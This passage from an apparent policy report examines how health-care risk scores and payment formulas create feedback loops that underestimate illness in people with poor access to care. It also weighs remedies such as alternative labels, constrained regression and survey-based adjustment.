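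Some scores that doctors use for individual patients can also guide budgets. Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) write in *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* that Scotland's SPARRA scores can help to estimate demand and allocate resources. Wales has a similar score, PRISM. The protocol for a trial of it, *Predictive risk stratification model*, also mentions planning staff and resources. Neither work followed a budget from one year to the next, so the payment loop remains hypothetical for these scores.

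Researchers could test for this feedback loop when a government changes its funding formula for a reason unrelated to health, such as a new population count. They would check whether towns that gained money then used more care, and whether that extra use raised their next budgets. They would also need a separate measure of illness, because the money might have gone where people needed it.

### Testing people already known to be at risk

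Suppose a clinic has 1,000 tests for two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group have a disease. It gives 600 tests to the first group and 400 to the second, choosing people at random within each. If the tests are perfect, it will find about 60 cases in the first group and 40 in the second. A model that counts everyone without a positive test as healthy will estimate that about 6 percent of the first group and 4 percent of the second have the disease. If the clinic divides next year's tests in proportion to those estimates, the first group will again get about 60 percent of them.

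Chang, Sjoding and Wiens (2022), in *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*, studied how testing two groups unequally affects a model. They proved that it causes no gap in performance if the groups have the same features and the same risks, because the model then can't tell them apart. If the groups differ, testing one less than the other at the same level of risk can make the model worse at ranking members of the less-tested group. Simulations confirmed this. Testing rates also differed between groups in real intensive care records, although different risks could explain some of that difference. Chang and colleagues warn that doctors who follow the model may keep testing too few people, but they did not observe this.

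Data from real patients provide better evidence that a known risk factor leads to extra diagnoses. *Familial risks in prostate cancer between brothers and half-brothers* (Hemminki, Zitricky and colleagues, 2026) followed 1.17 million Swedish men. Within a year of a brother's diagnosis, a man was 3.4 times as likely to be diagnosed as a man with no affected close relative. More than ten years after the brother's diagnosis, he was only twice as likely.

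The genes two brothers share don't change over time, so inherited risk alone can't easily explain why the figure is highest just after one of them is diagnosed. The news probably sends many men to a doctor, and doctors can find prostate cancers that would never have caused symptoms. The peak came after two to three years among half-brothers with the same mother, who usually grew up together, and after seven to ten years among those with the same father. This fits the idea that brothers in less contact hear the news later, but the study had few half-brothers with cancer.

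Family history is a real risk factor, since the risk remained doubled after ten years. But a model trained on diagnoses will overestimate its effect, and doctors who follow the model will test even more of the same men. H. Gilbert Welch, who led the 2011 study of regional diagnosis rates, and Otis Brawley of the American Cancer Society made this argument in 2018. According to PBS's *Too many cancer screens skew how we understand risk factors, study says*, they cited a 2016 study that concluded doctors had overestimated the risk from family history by nearly half.

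Welch and Brawley suggest studying deaths from cancer, which depend less on who gets tested. American women are diagnosed with thyroid cancer about three times as often as men but die of it at almost the same rate. To show the whole feedback loop, researchers would need to test a random sample of people regardless of their scores and check whether the gap between their results and the ordinary records grew after doctors began using the model.

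### Codes that follow the payment formula

As described earlier, insurers and hospitals record more of the diagnoses that raise their payments. If those extra codes then change the payment formula, the result is a feedback loop.

In the earlier example of two hospitals with identical surgical patients, the average cost of a patient with an anaemia code fell from $20,000 to $15,500 once one hospital began using software to find the mild cases. A payer that recalculated its formula would pay less for each code. The other hospital, whose coded patients still cost $20,000, would lose money on them and have a reason to buy the software. Once it did, the average would drop to $14,000. Recalculating the formula limits how much the payer spends on each code, but it also pushes hospitals that code few mild cases to code more of them.

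This feedback is less direct in Medicare. CMS calculates the HCC weights from people in traditional Medicare, so the diagnosis codes that private insurers add for their own members raise those insurers' payments without changing the weights. The weights would change only if doctors who treat patients from both traditional Medicare and private plans recorded more diagnoses for all of them.

The first half of this loop is well documented, but the second half is an inference from how such formulas work. CMS sometimes changes which diagnoses affect payment, so researchers could test the inference by checking whether a code becomes rarer when it no longer raises payment, and whether patients' laboratory results change at the same time.

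### Extra care and extra records

Carol's high spending could get her into a care management programme, where a nurse might notice that she also has high blood pressure. Her visits and new diagnosis would then raise her score for the following year. Denise, who is just as ill, would have no such visits or diagnosis to raise hers.

*Effects and costs of implementing predictive risk stratification in primary care* (Snooks, Bailey-Jones and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial in Wales that tested how giving doctors a risk score changes patients' use of care. The score, PRISM, uses 37 variables, including past hospital and family doctor records, to predict a person's risk of emergency admission. Researchers introduced it to 32 practices in random order, so the practices still waiting served as a comparison. Among 230,099 patients, emergency admissions rose by 1 percent, emergency department visits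 by 3 percent and outpatient visits by 5 percent. Costs rose by £76 per person. The health service updates the scores every month, so the additional use could affect later scores without any retraining.

This trial provides randomised evidence that introducing a score can change the record, but weaker evidence that the change came from extra care for high scorers. The increase in outpatient visits came mainly from the people with the lowest scores. For the people with the highest scores, emergency admissions rose when the researchers analysed the logarithms of the rates but fell slightly when they used the original rates. Practices were also paid to review high-risk patients, so the trial measured the combined effect of the software and the payments.

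The trial did not test whether the extra visits led to higher scores and still more care. Researchers could test this by following people just above and just below a programme's threshold for several years and comparing their scores. The two groups would start almost equally ill, so a growing difference between their scores would probably come from the programme.

### The Camden trial

Care management programmes often enrol patients just after a bad period, which makes the programmes' effects hard to judge from the records. The Camden Coalition of Healthcare Providers, in one of the poorest cities in the United States, used daily hospital data to find people with very frequent admissions. Nurses, social workers and health workers visited them at home, went with them to appointments and helped them apply for benefits. The programme became famous after a 2011 article in The New Yorker, and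 other cities copied it.

In *Health Care Hotspotting*, Finkelstein, Zhou and colleagues (2020) randomly assigned 800 hospital patients to the programme or to ordinary care. Within 180 days of leaving hospital, 62.3 percent of the programme's patients had been readmitted, compared with 61.7 percent of those in ordinary care. The 95 percent confidence interval for the difference ran from a reduction of 6 percentage points to an increase of nearly 8, so a small benefit remains possible.

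The trial enrolled only patients who had been in hospital in the previous six months, so the share hospitalised before enrolment was 100 percent and could only stay the same or fall. In the six months after enrolment, it fell by 38 percentage points among the programme's patients. Without a comparison group, that fall would have made the programme look very successful.

People chosen at an extreme moment tend to move back towards their usual level whether or not anyone helps them, which statisticians call regression to the mean. Patients in the trial averaged 0.74 admissions 7 to 12 months before enrolment, 1.75 in the last six months before it, and about 1.5 in the six months after it. When Finkelstein and colleagues instead used 12 to 18 months before enrolment as the baseline, the chance of admission appeared to rise by 29 percentage points.

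The same thing happens to risk scores. In the Scottish data, the people with the highest SPARRA scores in 2015 had lower scores on average over the next two years.

The Camden programme did change what patients' records contained. A follow-up of patients on Medicaid found that it raised the share who saw a doctor or other clinician outside hospital within 14 days of discharge from 27.1 percent to about 42 percent, according to J-PAL's *Health Care Hotspotting in the United States*. A year after discharge, its patients were still somewhat more likely to have had such a visit. A model that uses frequent outpatient visits as a sign of illness would therefore rate them as sicker than the comparison group, although both groups had been admitted to hospital about equally often.

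Yang, Wiest and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data in *Hospital Readmissions by Variation in Engagement in the Health Care Hotspotting Trial* and found that patients who participated more in the programme returned to hospital less often within 30 and 90 days. Three of the five researchers worked for the Coalition. Patients' level of participation was not randomly assigned, so this finding depends more on assumptions than the original comparison does.

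### When a programme works too well for its own model

A programme that prevents hospital stays creates a loop in the opposite direction, because it lowers its patients' recorded costs. Suppose people with heart failure cost $20,000 a year without extra care and $14,000 with it, while people with lung disease cost $16,000 without it and $11,000 with it. The programme has room for only one group, and each year it retrains its model on the past year's costs and picks the group with the higher predicted cost.

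| Year | Group enrolled | Cost of heart failure patients | Cost of lung patients | Group chosen for next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heart failure | $14,000 | $16,000 | Lung disease |
| 2 | Lung disease | $20,000 | $11,000 | Heart failure |
| 3 | Heart failure | $14,000 | $16,000 | Lung disease |

The programme drops each group of patients as soon as it has helped them. Keeping the heart failure patients would save $6,000 a person every year, compared with only $5,000 for the lung patients, but the model's data don't show what anyone would have cost without help.

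Liley and colleagues faced this problem when they developed version 4 of SPARRA. Family doctors had been able to see version 3 scores since about 2012, and the researchers trained the new version on records from 2013 to 2018. If doctors had used the old score to keep people with a certain risk factor out of hospital, that factor would look harmless in the records, and version 4 would underestimate those people's risk. The researchers suggest showing doctors whichever of the two scores is higher, although this makes predictions slightly less accurate.

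The same effect could make a new version look better than it is. Of the 50,000 people each version ranked highest, about 4,000 more were admitted to hospital in version 4's group than in version 3's. But some of the people version 3 seemed to rank too high may have stayed out of hospital because their doctors saw the score and acted in time.

Nobody has shown that this happened in Scotland. The researchers found that a model trained on early data predicted just as well up to three years later. But doctors were using version 3 throughout that time, so the test can't show what the records would have looked like without its scores. Hospitals could measure the effect by hiding a random sample of scores from doctors, if they considered that ethical, or by recording whom doctors contacted because of a score.

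The effect on later records may be small if most programmes prevent few hospital stays. *Implementing emergency admission risk prediction in general practice* cites a 2015 review of 36 studies of case management, which found no significant difference in total cost, deaths or use of care. A model retrained after such a programme might stop flagging some patients simply because their use of care had already peaked.

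### Simulations of models that learn from their own effects

Adam and colleagues used intensive care records from 31,269 patients at a Boston hospital to simulate how a model's errors can enter the data it later learns from. They imagined a model that wrongly predicts a patient will die. The doctor believes the prediction and gives only pain relief, the patient dies, and the prediction then looks correct in the record. They changed the recorded outcome to death for survivors whom the model had wrongly flagged, updated the model on the altered data, and repeated the process.

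The model first flagged 20 percent of the survivors, and that share rose with every update. It still ranked sicker patients above healthier ones about as well as before, but all its predictions drifted upwards, so more people crossed the threshold. An analyst who checked only the ranking would have missed the problem.

In another test, a model trained once and never updated did worse than one updated every year with clean data, but better than one updated with data that its own mistakes had altered. Updating with only the most recent year's data, which is often good advice when medical practice changes, was one of the worst choices. False alarms increased much less when the simulated doctors were more sceptical of the model.

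Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated the opposite case, in which a correct warning saves the patient and the record shows a dangerous set of symptoms followed by survival. Even when only 5 percent of correct warnings prevented a death, one round of retraining cut the share of survivors whom the model correctly left unflagged from 44 to 27 percent. In the published version, losses ranged from 9 to 39 percent of the original figure, depending on the conditions, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

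Saved lives may not account for the whole decline. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that 1 percent of the patients whom the model correctly classified as safe would die because staff neglected them. If 100 of 1,000 patients would otherwise die, a model that flagged 90 of them would prevent four or five deaths at the 5 percent rate. If it left 44 percent of the other 900 unflagged, neglect would add about four deaths. These patients would have looked healthy, so their deaths could degrade a retrained model's predictions at least as much as the rescues.

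One model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, a hospital used a model that predicted kidney injury and then built a new model to predict death. Kidney injury had come shortly before 404 of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data. When half of the kidney model's correct warnings worked, the data contained 185 fewer of those deaths, and the share of survivors the new model correctly left unflagged fell from 63 to 54 percent. Leaving out the treated patients, or marking them in the data, did not fully fix the models. Both methods also require a record of which predictions doctors acted on.

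These simulations use invented outcomes, so they show how a loop can damage a model but not how often it does. They also concern deaths in hospital, which staff almost always record. A cost score would have the added problem that some illness is never recorded.

### When good accuracy hides harm

A model can become more accurate because it harms people. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with advanced cancer. The hospital keeps treating the patients whom a model expects to live longest, who are those with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

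Suppose there are 100 patients of each kind:

| | Everyone treated | Only slow-growing tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Alive after six months: slow-growing tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Alive after six months: fast-growing tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Model's chance of ranking a survivor above a patient who died | 0.60 | 0.70 |

Twenty more patients die under the new policy, but the model appears to have improved because the difference between the groups is now larger. Van Amsterdam and colleagues proved that this can happen in a simple setting where doctors previously treated everyone alike and the model divides patients into two groups by one feature.

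A calibration test would reveal a change here, since the model predicted that 50 percent of patients with fast-growing tumours would survive and only 30 percent did. But if the hospital retrained the model, it would predict 30 percent and appear well calibrated in the next test. The same could happen to people who already had poor access to care. A model might correctly predict that they will do badly, doctors might then save a scarce treatment for others, and the results would seem to justify the decision.

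Van Amsterdam and colleagues also proved that, in their setting, a model that stays well calibrated after doctors begin using it has not changed anyone's outcomes. A useful model should often become less accurate. If doctors give cholesterol medicine to people with a high predicted risk of a heart attack and it works, many of the predicted heart attacks won't happen. A hospital that judged models only by their accuracy could therefore keep the radiotherapy model and withdraw the one that helped prevent heart attacks. To find out which model helped, the hospital would have to compare the health of patients treated with and without each one, ideally by choosing at random which doctors use it.

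## Ways to correct the problem and what each one costs

A health system whose model underestimates illness in people with poor access can train it on a different label or change its features. A government that pays insurers or local health services can also change its payment formula. Each remedy reduces accuracy or takes money or effort, and most still depend on records that people with poor access are less likely to have.

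### Other labels

In the 2019 label experiment, predicting chronic conditions instead of cost selected patients who were sicker but accounted for less of total spending. The lower share of spending would matter to an insurer forecasting its bills, but much less to a programme looking for sick people. A condition still has to be diagnosed to be recorded, though, and the alternatives also have problems with access.

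| Label | What it captures | How access still affects it |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable hospital admissions | Serious illness that earlier care might have prevented | The person has to reach a hospital and get a bed |
| Biomarkers, such as blood sugar | Illness measured on the same scale for everyone | Only people who had the test have a result |
| Death | The worst outcome, with nearly complete records | Poor care can cause it, and it misses pain and disability |
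| Function, such as being able to dress or climb stairs | The effect of illness on daily life | Somebody has to assess it, often at an appointment |
| Patient-reported health | Symptoms that no doctor has seen | Some people can't or don't answer, and people used to poor health may call it normal |

Suppose 100 people who live near a hospital and 100 who live far away get infections that need hospital care. If 90 of the first group and 60 of the second are admitted, a model trained on admissions will predict a third less risk for the second group. Such a model can also overestimate risk for people without a regular doctor, because they may end up in hospital with problems that a clinic could have treated.

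Even a model trained to predict death can work less well for some groups than for others. Gulamali and colleagues found such a bias when they predicted death using data from a US national health survey. They reduced it by up to 80 percent by using their AEquity method to choose whose data to add. This remedy requires more data on those people.

Combining labels helps only if some of them are less biased than the rest. Suppose two groups are equally ill, but the group with poor access has 70 percent of the other's spending, 80 percent of its recorded conditions and 90 percent of its admissions. An equally weighted index of these three measures would put the poor-access group's need at 80 percent of the other group's. Adding a home survey that correctly showed the groups to be equally ill would raise this only to 85 percent, so the survey alone would be more accurate. Choosing the weights also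 requires a value judgment, such as how many hospital stays should count as much as losing the ability to walk.

Little evidence shows which label works best. The 2019 experiment and the AEquity test compared only total cost, avoidable cost and chronic conditions. A health system that wanted to try function or patient-reported health as labels would usually have to collect the data first. It could send nurses to a random sample of homes, train the model on what they found and then apply the model to everyone.

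Even a perfect label would not fill the gaps in Denise's record, so the model still couldn't distinguish her from a healthy woman who has no reason to see a doctor.

### Removing features and adding measures of access

Leaving out features that mainly reflect access can help when the label is biased. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found this when they removed past spending and other features from a cost model. In payment formulas, leaving out such features may also sacrifice little accuracy. McGuire, Zink and Rose, in *Simplifying and Improving the Performance of Risk Adjustment Systems*, dropped every feature based on drug claims from a federal formula for paying insurers, then used machine learning to discard many of the diagnoses. The simpler versions fitted spending at least as well as the existing formula.

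A shorter formula also gives insurers fewer codes to search for. But McGuire and colleagues' design included reinsurance, which covers part of the cost of the most expensive members, so their result does not show that dropping the features alone would have no downside.

The opposite approach is to include access to care as an input to the model. In the All of Us study, Zink and colleagues added a feature to their diabetes model that marked people who had neither delayed care nor struggled to afford it. The model ranked people no better overall, but it found slightly more of the new cases among those who had delayed care. Adding participants' self-reported conditions helped far more.

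A marker for poor access changes the prediction in much the same way for everyone who has it, so it doesn't show which of them are ill, as a list of conditions does. If the label is biased, the marker can even lower the scores of people with poor access, as in the earlier example of two groups with good and poor access.

Self-reported conditions are rarely available in ordinary clinics, so using them means paying for surveys. Zink and colleagues suggest looking for signs of poor access in doctors' notes and visit histories instead. That would be cheaper, but notes exist only for people who have had appointments.

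### Correcting for local diagnostic practice

Finkelstein and colleagues used their study of people who moved to calculate a correction factor for each of 306 American regions. A payer would multiply the region's average risk score by the factor. With invented starting scores and their estimates for the two most extreme regions:

Miami: 1.20 × 0.87 ≈ 1.04

St. Paul: 0.94 × 1.10 ≈ 1.03

Miami's patients looked 28 percent sicker before the correction and about 1 percent sicker after it. Payments to insurers would change in the same proportions as the scores. Finkelstein and colleagues suggest that researchers could also use the factors when they compare treatments or rate hospitals.

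The correction is right only for the average person in a region. If Denise lived in Miami, her score would fall by 13 percent along with everyone else's, even though nobody had recorded her nerve damage. An insurer that coded more diagnoses than other insurers in the region would keep most of its advantage, because the same factor would apply to all of them.

The estimated effect of a place includes access to care, so where clinics are close and doctors find more disease, the correction would treat some real disease as overdiagnosis. The correction factors come from older people on Medicare and predate AI scribes, so a payer would need to re-estimate them regularly and check whether they hold for younger people.

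### The dispute over race

Doctors have long used formulas that adjust for race, and some have harmed patients. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* describes one that raised Black patients' estimated kidney function by about 16 percent, on the theory that Black Americans have more muscle. The adjustment made diseased kidneys look healthier, which delayed diagnosis and access to transplants. Medical societies have since removed race from several formulas. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* reports that in 2023 an American Thoracic Society panel decided doctors should not consider race when interpreting lung tests.

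In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) argue that race can be useful when a feature is less reliable for one group than another. They studied 77,836 adults, mostly recruited at community health centres in the southeastern United States. To predict who would develop colorectal cancer within ten years, they compared a model that ignored race with one that included it and allowed the effect of family history to differ between Black and White participants.

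| | Black participants | White participants |
|---|---|---|
| Reported a family history of colorectal cancer | 5.9% | 8.4% |
| Did not know their family history | 7.2% | 4.4% |
| Developed colorectal cancer within ten years | 1.5% | 1.3% |
| Odds of cancer with a reported family history, relative to without | 1.02 | 1.80 |

White participants who reported a family history had much higher odds of cancer than those who didn't, but among Black participants the odds were almost the same either way. The model without race treated a "no" as equally strong evidence of low risk in both groups, and it underestimated Black participants' risk. Adding race corrected most of the underestimate. Black participants then made up 74.4 percent of the half with the highest predicted risk, up from 66.1 percent. Adding race hardly changed how well the model ranked people. Among Black participants, the chance that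 it ranked a person who developed cancer above one who did not rose from 0.608 to 0.611.

Unreported family history probably explains only a small part of the difference in odds. If 10 percent of Black participants had a family history that raised their risk by 80 percent, but only 5.9 percent reported one, about 4 percent of those without a reported history would have an unreported one. That would raise the group's average risk by about 3.5 percent, so participants who reported a history would still have a risk about 74 percent higher than those who didn't. The researchers estimated a risk only 2 percent higher, and the upper limit of their confidence interval was 34 percent.

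False reports of family history, chance, or other differences between the groups must therefore account for much of the gap. The pattern remained when the researchers coded family history in other ways and added education, income and insurance to the model. Including race improved the predictions in these data, but it is less certain that the improvement came from correcting for unreported family history.

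Including race in a model that predicts cost could have the opposite effect, because Black patients in the 2019 audit had lower costs than equally ill White patients. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson warn that adjusting for race may not help when the label is biased. Their label came from cancer registries, death records and follow-up surveys, which depend much less on spending.

Race is also a crude measure of data quality. The adjusted model applies the same correction to a Black woman who knows her relatives' medical histories in detail and to one whose doctor never asked about them. Taking a better family history would help both without using race, though it would take more of the clinic's time.

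### Why payment formulas can preserve low spending

The feedback loop between past spending and budgets, described in the previous section, can also involve insurers. *Data transformations to improve the performance of health plan payment methods* (Bergquist, Layton and colleagues, 2019) gives an extreme example. Insurers lose money on people with cancer, so they restrict cancer care until each patient costs only $1,000 a year. A regulator then tries to help by basing payments on what cancer patients cost. But the payments reflect the restricted spending of $1,000, so insurers still have no reason to offer these patients more care.

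Bergquist and colleagues describe this with two equations, where X is the spending on each person and R is the payment for each person:

X = f(R): insurers and doctors respond to payments

R = g(X): the regulator calculates payments from spending

Spending can settle at a level that satisfies both equations but is still unfair. To address this, a regulator can constrain the formula or change the spending data that go into it. A more accurate g would only reproduce the existing spending more exactly.

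### Constrained regression

An ordinary regression chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible for everyone together. Constrained regression does the same, but accepts only weights that get a chosen group's average right:

Minimise: the sum of (actual spending − predicted spending)² over all people

Subject to: average predicted spending in the group = average actual spending in the group

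Suppose 400 of 1,200 people have a mental illness. The payment formula includes a code for severe mental illness, which 200 of them have, but not for milder illness, so it must pay the same for people with milder illness as for people with no mental illness. The regulator adds a second constraint that keeps total payments the same.

| | Severe illness | Milder illness | No mental illness | Average for all 400 with mental illness |
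|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 | 800 | 400 |
| Actual spending | $12,000 | $9,000 | $4,000 | $10,500 |
| Payment: ordinary regression | $12,000 | $5,000 | $5,000 | $8,500 |
| Payment: constrained regression | $17,000 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $10,500 |
| Payment: spending data raised by 10 percent | $12,850 | $4,830 | $4,830 | $8,840 |

Payments based on ordinary regression are $2,000 too low for the average person with mental illness. Constrained regression corrects this average, but only by making payments for severe illness too high. It also lowers payments for milder illness, which were already too low, so insurers have even more reason to avoid people who have it.

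The side effects can be smaller in a real formula, which has dozens of weights to adjust. Zink and Rose (2020), in *Fair regression for health care spending*, tested the method on 100,000 privately insured American adults. About 14 percent had a diagnosis of a mental health or substance use disorder, but the Medicare condition categories would have identified fewer than 3 percent. Ordinary regression underpaid for people with these diagnoses by $1,872 a person, while constrained regression underpaid by $46. With the constraint, the formula explained 12.4 percent of the variation in spending, down from 12.9 percent.

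As in the example, much of the money reached the group through a few codes. The weight for schizophrenia rose by 180 percent, which would give insurers a strong reason to record the diagnosis. Zink and Rose also found in simulations that constrained regression often did badly when the formula left out important features or had the wrong mathematical form. In one test with small samples, it predicted spending less accurately than using the average as everyone's prediction.

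A softer version penalises underpayment without forbidding it. It left a gap of $232 in the real data and did better in the simulations, but the results depended heavily on the size of the penalty. Tripling the penalty cut the explained variation to 9 percent and caused large overpayments.

### Changing the spending data before fitting

Bergquist and colleagues propose raising the recorded spending of an underserved group towards the level a policymaker wants, without changing the formula's features. The regulator then fits the formula to the altered data, with a constraint that keeps total payments the same.

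In the worked example, a 10 percent increase adds $1,050 to the average recorded spending of people with mental illness but raises their average payment by only $340. The rest goes to other people or is removed when the regulator balances the budget. An increase of about 59 percent would produce the same payments as constrained regression, because the formula has only two weights.

The two methods gave different results when applied to data on 1.5 million people in traditional Medicare. The table shows average payment minus actual spending, so a negative number means underpayment.

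| | Ordinary regression | Spending data raised by 10 percent | Constrained regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental illness only | $415 | $748 | $1,058 |
| Mental illness with cancer, diabetes or heart disease | −$1,026 | −$257 | −$434 |
| Heart disease only | −$101 | −$214 | −$256 |
| None of these conditions | $273 | −$56 | $68 |
| Variation in spending explained | 11.38% | 11.32% | 11.35% |

Both methods helped the patients with the largest shortfall and barely reduced overall accuracy, but they also increased an existing overpayment and lowered payments for people with heart disease. Bergquist and colleagues preferred altering the data because it brought payments closer to costs across the groups as a whole. They chose 10 percent arbitrarily, and a government would have to defend whatever number it picked.

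The method did much less for people in low-income areas, who received $162 less care than equally ill people in richer areas. Raising their recorded spending by 10 percent increased payments for them by only $25 a person, because no feature in the formula closely matched where they lived. Adding a feature for low-income areas without altering the data reduced payments for them by $127, because the formula then reflected how little care they had received.

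Using the feature and the altered data together raised payments by $867. But the published averages imply that total payments would also rise by about 6 percent, because payments for people in richer areas did not fall enough to offset the increase. With a fixed budget, the gain would be smaller.

### Paying above past spending

McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2023) argue in *Risk Adjustment And Promoting Health Equity In Population-Based Payment* that payments for disadvantaged groups should exceed what those groups now cost. They found that Medicare's formula already overpredicts annual spending for Black and Hispanic members by $376 to $1,264, because these members get less care than White members despite being in worse health. A more accurate formula would remove this extra money.

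The same problem affects proposals to base payments on social disadvantage, which insurers would find harder to exaggerate than diagnoses. Tradeoffs' *How a Medicare Payment Fix Could Worsen Disparities* reports that Medicare spent $85 less on people who had not finished high school than on better-educated people in the same county. A formula that included education could therefore pay less for people with less schooling.

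Reitsma, McGuire and Rose (2025), in *Algorithms to Improve Fairness in Medicare Risk Adjustment*, worked out how a government might set higher payments. They fitted a spending model to White members of traditional Medicare and used it to predict what members of other groups would cost if they received care the way White members do. The predictions exceeded actual spending by $518 for Black members, $513 for Hispanic members, $604 for Asian and Pacific Islander members and $300 for American Indian and Alaska Native members.

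The researchers tested two ways to add these amounts to payments for 4.4 million people. One was constrained regression, and the other left the formula unchanged but added a fixed sum for each member of a group. The second method funded this by cutting the payment for every White member equally, by about $68 a year based on the researchers' figures. Both methods reduced the share of variation explained by less than 0.1 percentage points. Constrained regression generally sent more of the money to poorer counties and did not use race as a feature.

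These targets may be too low because the model compared people with the same number of diagnoses, which does not account for undiagnosed illness. The targets also use White members' spending as the standard for the right amount, although some of it may be wasteful.

Some public programmes already pay more for disadvantaged people. Massachusetts has included social factors in its Medicaid payments since 2016, according to *Paying for Medical and Social Complexity in Massachusetts Medicaid*. Medicare has tested extra payments to groups of doctors and hospitals that care for disadvantaged patients. Powell, Chamberlain and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Policy Changes for Adjusting Payment to Address Health Disparities*, showed that changing the measure of local disadvantage used to set these payments affects who gets the money.

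England adjusts the budgets of whole areas. Its main formula estimates need largely from past use of care, which may be too low where people have trouble getting it. NHS England therefore distributes about a tenth of the main local budget according to avoidable deaths. Suppose two areas have the same estimated need, but one has 60 percent of their combined avoidable deaths:

Share of the budget: 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 60% = 51%

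That area gets 51 percent of the money instead of 50. The adjustment doesn't depend on anyone having visited a doctor, but it misses illnesses that cause suffering without killing. The one-tenth share is a judgement, since nobody has measured how much need goes unmet. The money goes to the area's health service, which may not spend it on the people who were going without care.

### Asking people how they are

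McWilliams, Weinreb and colleagues (2025), in *Use of patient health survey data for risk adjustment*, propose replacing some of the diagnoses in Medicare's formula with people's answers to health surveys. Insurers can't change those answers by searching old charts. In tests on existing survey data, the combined score reduced the reward for coding extra diagnoses and shifted payments toward greater equity. It also modestly weakened insurers' incentive to seek out profitable members. Medicare has already used surveys of daily functioning to adjust payments to certain plans for frail people.

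Surveying every member each year would be expensive, but a sample gives an imprecise average. If predicted spending has a standard deviation of $6,000 across members, the average has a standard error of $300 with 400 answers and $100 with 3,600. People who are very ill, or who don't speak the survey's language, may also be less likely to reply. McWilliams and colleagues think these problems are manageable, but describe their work as a proof of concept.

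Reducing the reward for coding would also cost insurers money, some of which now pays for members' additional benefits. Harvard Medical School's *Editorial Flags Costly Flaws* notes that reform could reduce those benefits and meet political resistance.

### Whether a payment formula should predict cost

These payment remedies are based on the view that a formula should do more than predict spending. In *A Machine Learning Model to Improve Risk Adjustment Accuracy in Medicare*, Shenfeld, Warrenburg and colleagues (2026) instead aim for accuracy. They trained a model called Franklin on the same data as the HCC score to predict a person's costs over one year more accurately than that score does.

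There is a good case for this goal. Insurers have a reason to avoid any group whose payments don't cover its costs, so deliberately paying less for some people to help others can give insurers new groups to avoid. A government that wants more care in poor areas could instead fund clinics, transport and interpreters directly. The public could then see what the money bought, whereas an insurer might keep a higher payment as profit.

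McWilliams and colleagues reply that risk adjustment should serve the social goals of the payment system, and that accurate prediction is not its purpose. If a group gets too little care, an accurate formula gives insurers only enough money to keep providing that same amount. A separate programme to correct this would have to work against the main payment system, which is usually far larger. Raising payments for the group within the main system requires money from elsewhere, and their conclusion, quoted in AJMC's *Adding social factors to risk adjustment not enough to reach health equity*, includes paying less than current spending for other groups.

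The disagreement depends partly on what insurers do with extra money. Bergquist and colleagues assume that insurers spend more on a group when they are paid more for it. They cite research showing that Medicare Advantage insurers cut services for unprofitable patients, which is evidence that low payments reduce spending but not that higher payments raise it. Medicare's formula already pays more than Black and Hispanic members cost, yet Reitsma and colleagues note that gaps in access persist in Medicare Advantage. The extra payments have not closed those gaps, though the gaps might be wider without them. A government could test whether higher payments help by raising them in randomly chosen counties and measuring whether the intended people get more care and become healthier.

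### Choosing people by how much they would benefit

A third view is that care management programmes should choose people by expected benefit, not by cost or illness:

Expected benefit = expected health with the programme − expected health without it

Estimating a programme's effect usually requires a large randomised trial. If 60 percent of patients return to hospital without the programme and 50 percent return with it, a trial would need about 390 people in each arm to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. To detect the same effect separately in ten kinds of patient, it would need about 7,700 people in all, compared with the 800 in the Camden trial.

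Payers sometimes ignore benefit even when they could estimate it. *Incentive payments are not related to expected health gain* examined bonuses for British family doctors. The researchers estimated that vaccinating every patient with diabetes against flu would save 4.1 lives in an average practice. Practices could exclude some patients, and without the 13 percent they excluded, the estimate fell to 3.6 lives, or 0.036 for each percentage point of extra coverage. The size of the bonuses was unrelated to health gains calculated this way.

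How much a patient benefits from a programme also depends on access. If a programme offered weekly appointments with a nurse at a clinic, Carol would attend most of them, while Denise, who has no car, would miss most. A trial would correctly show that the programme helps people like Carol more, and a model trained on the results would rank Carol above Denise for a place. If the nurse drove to patients' homes instead, Denise might benefit more, because she has had less care so far. The health system would learn this only by testing home visits, which cost more per patient.
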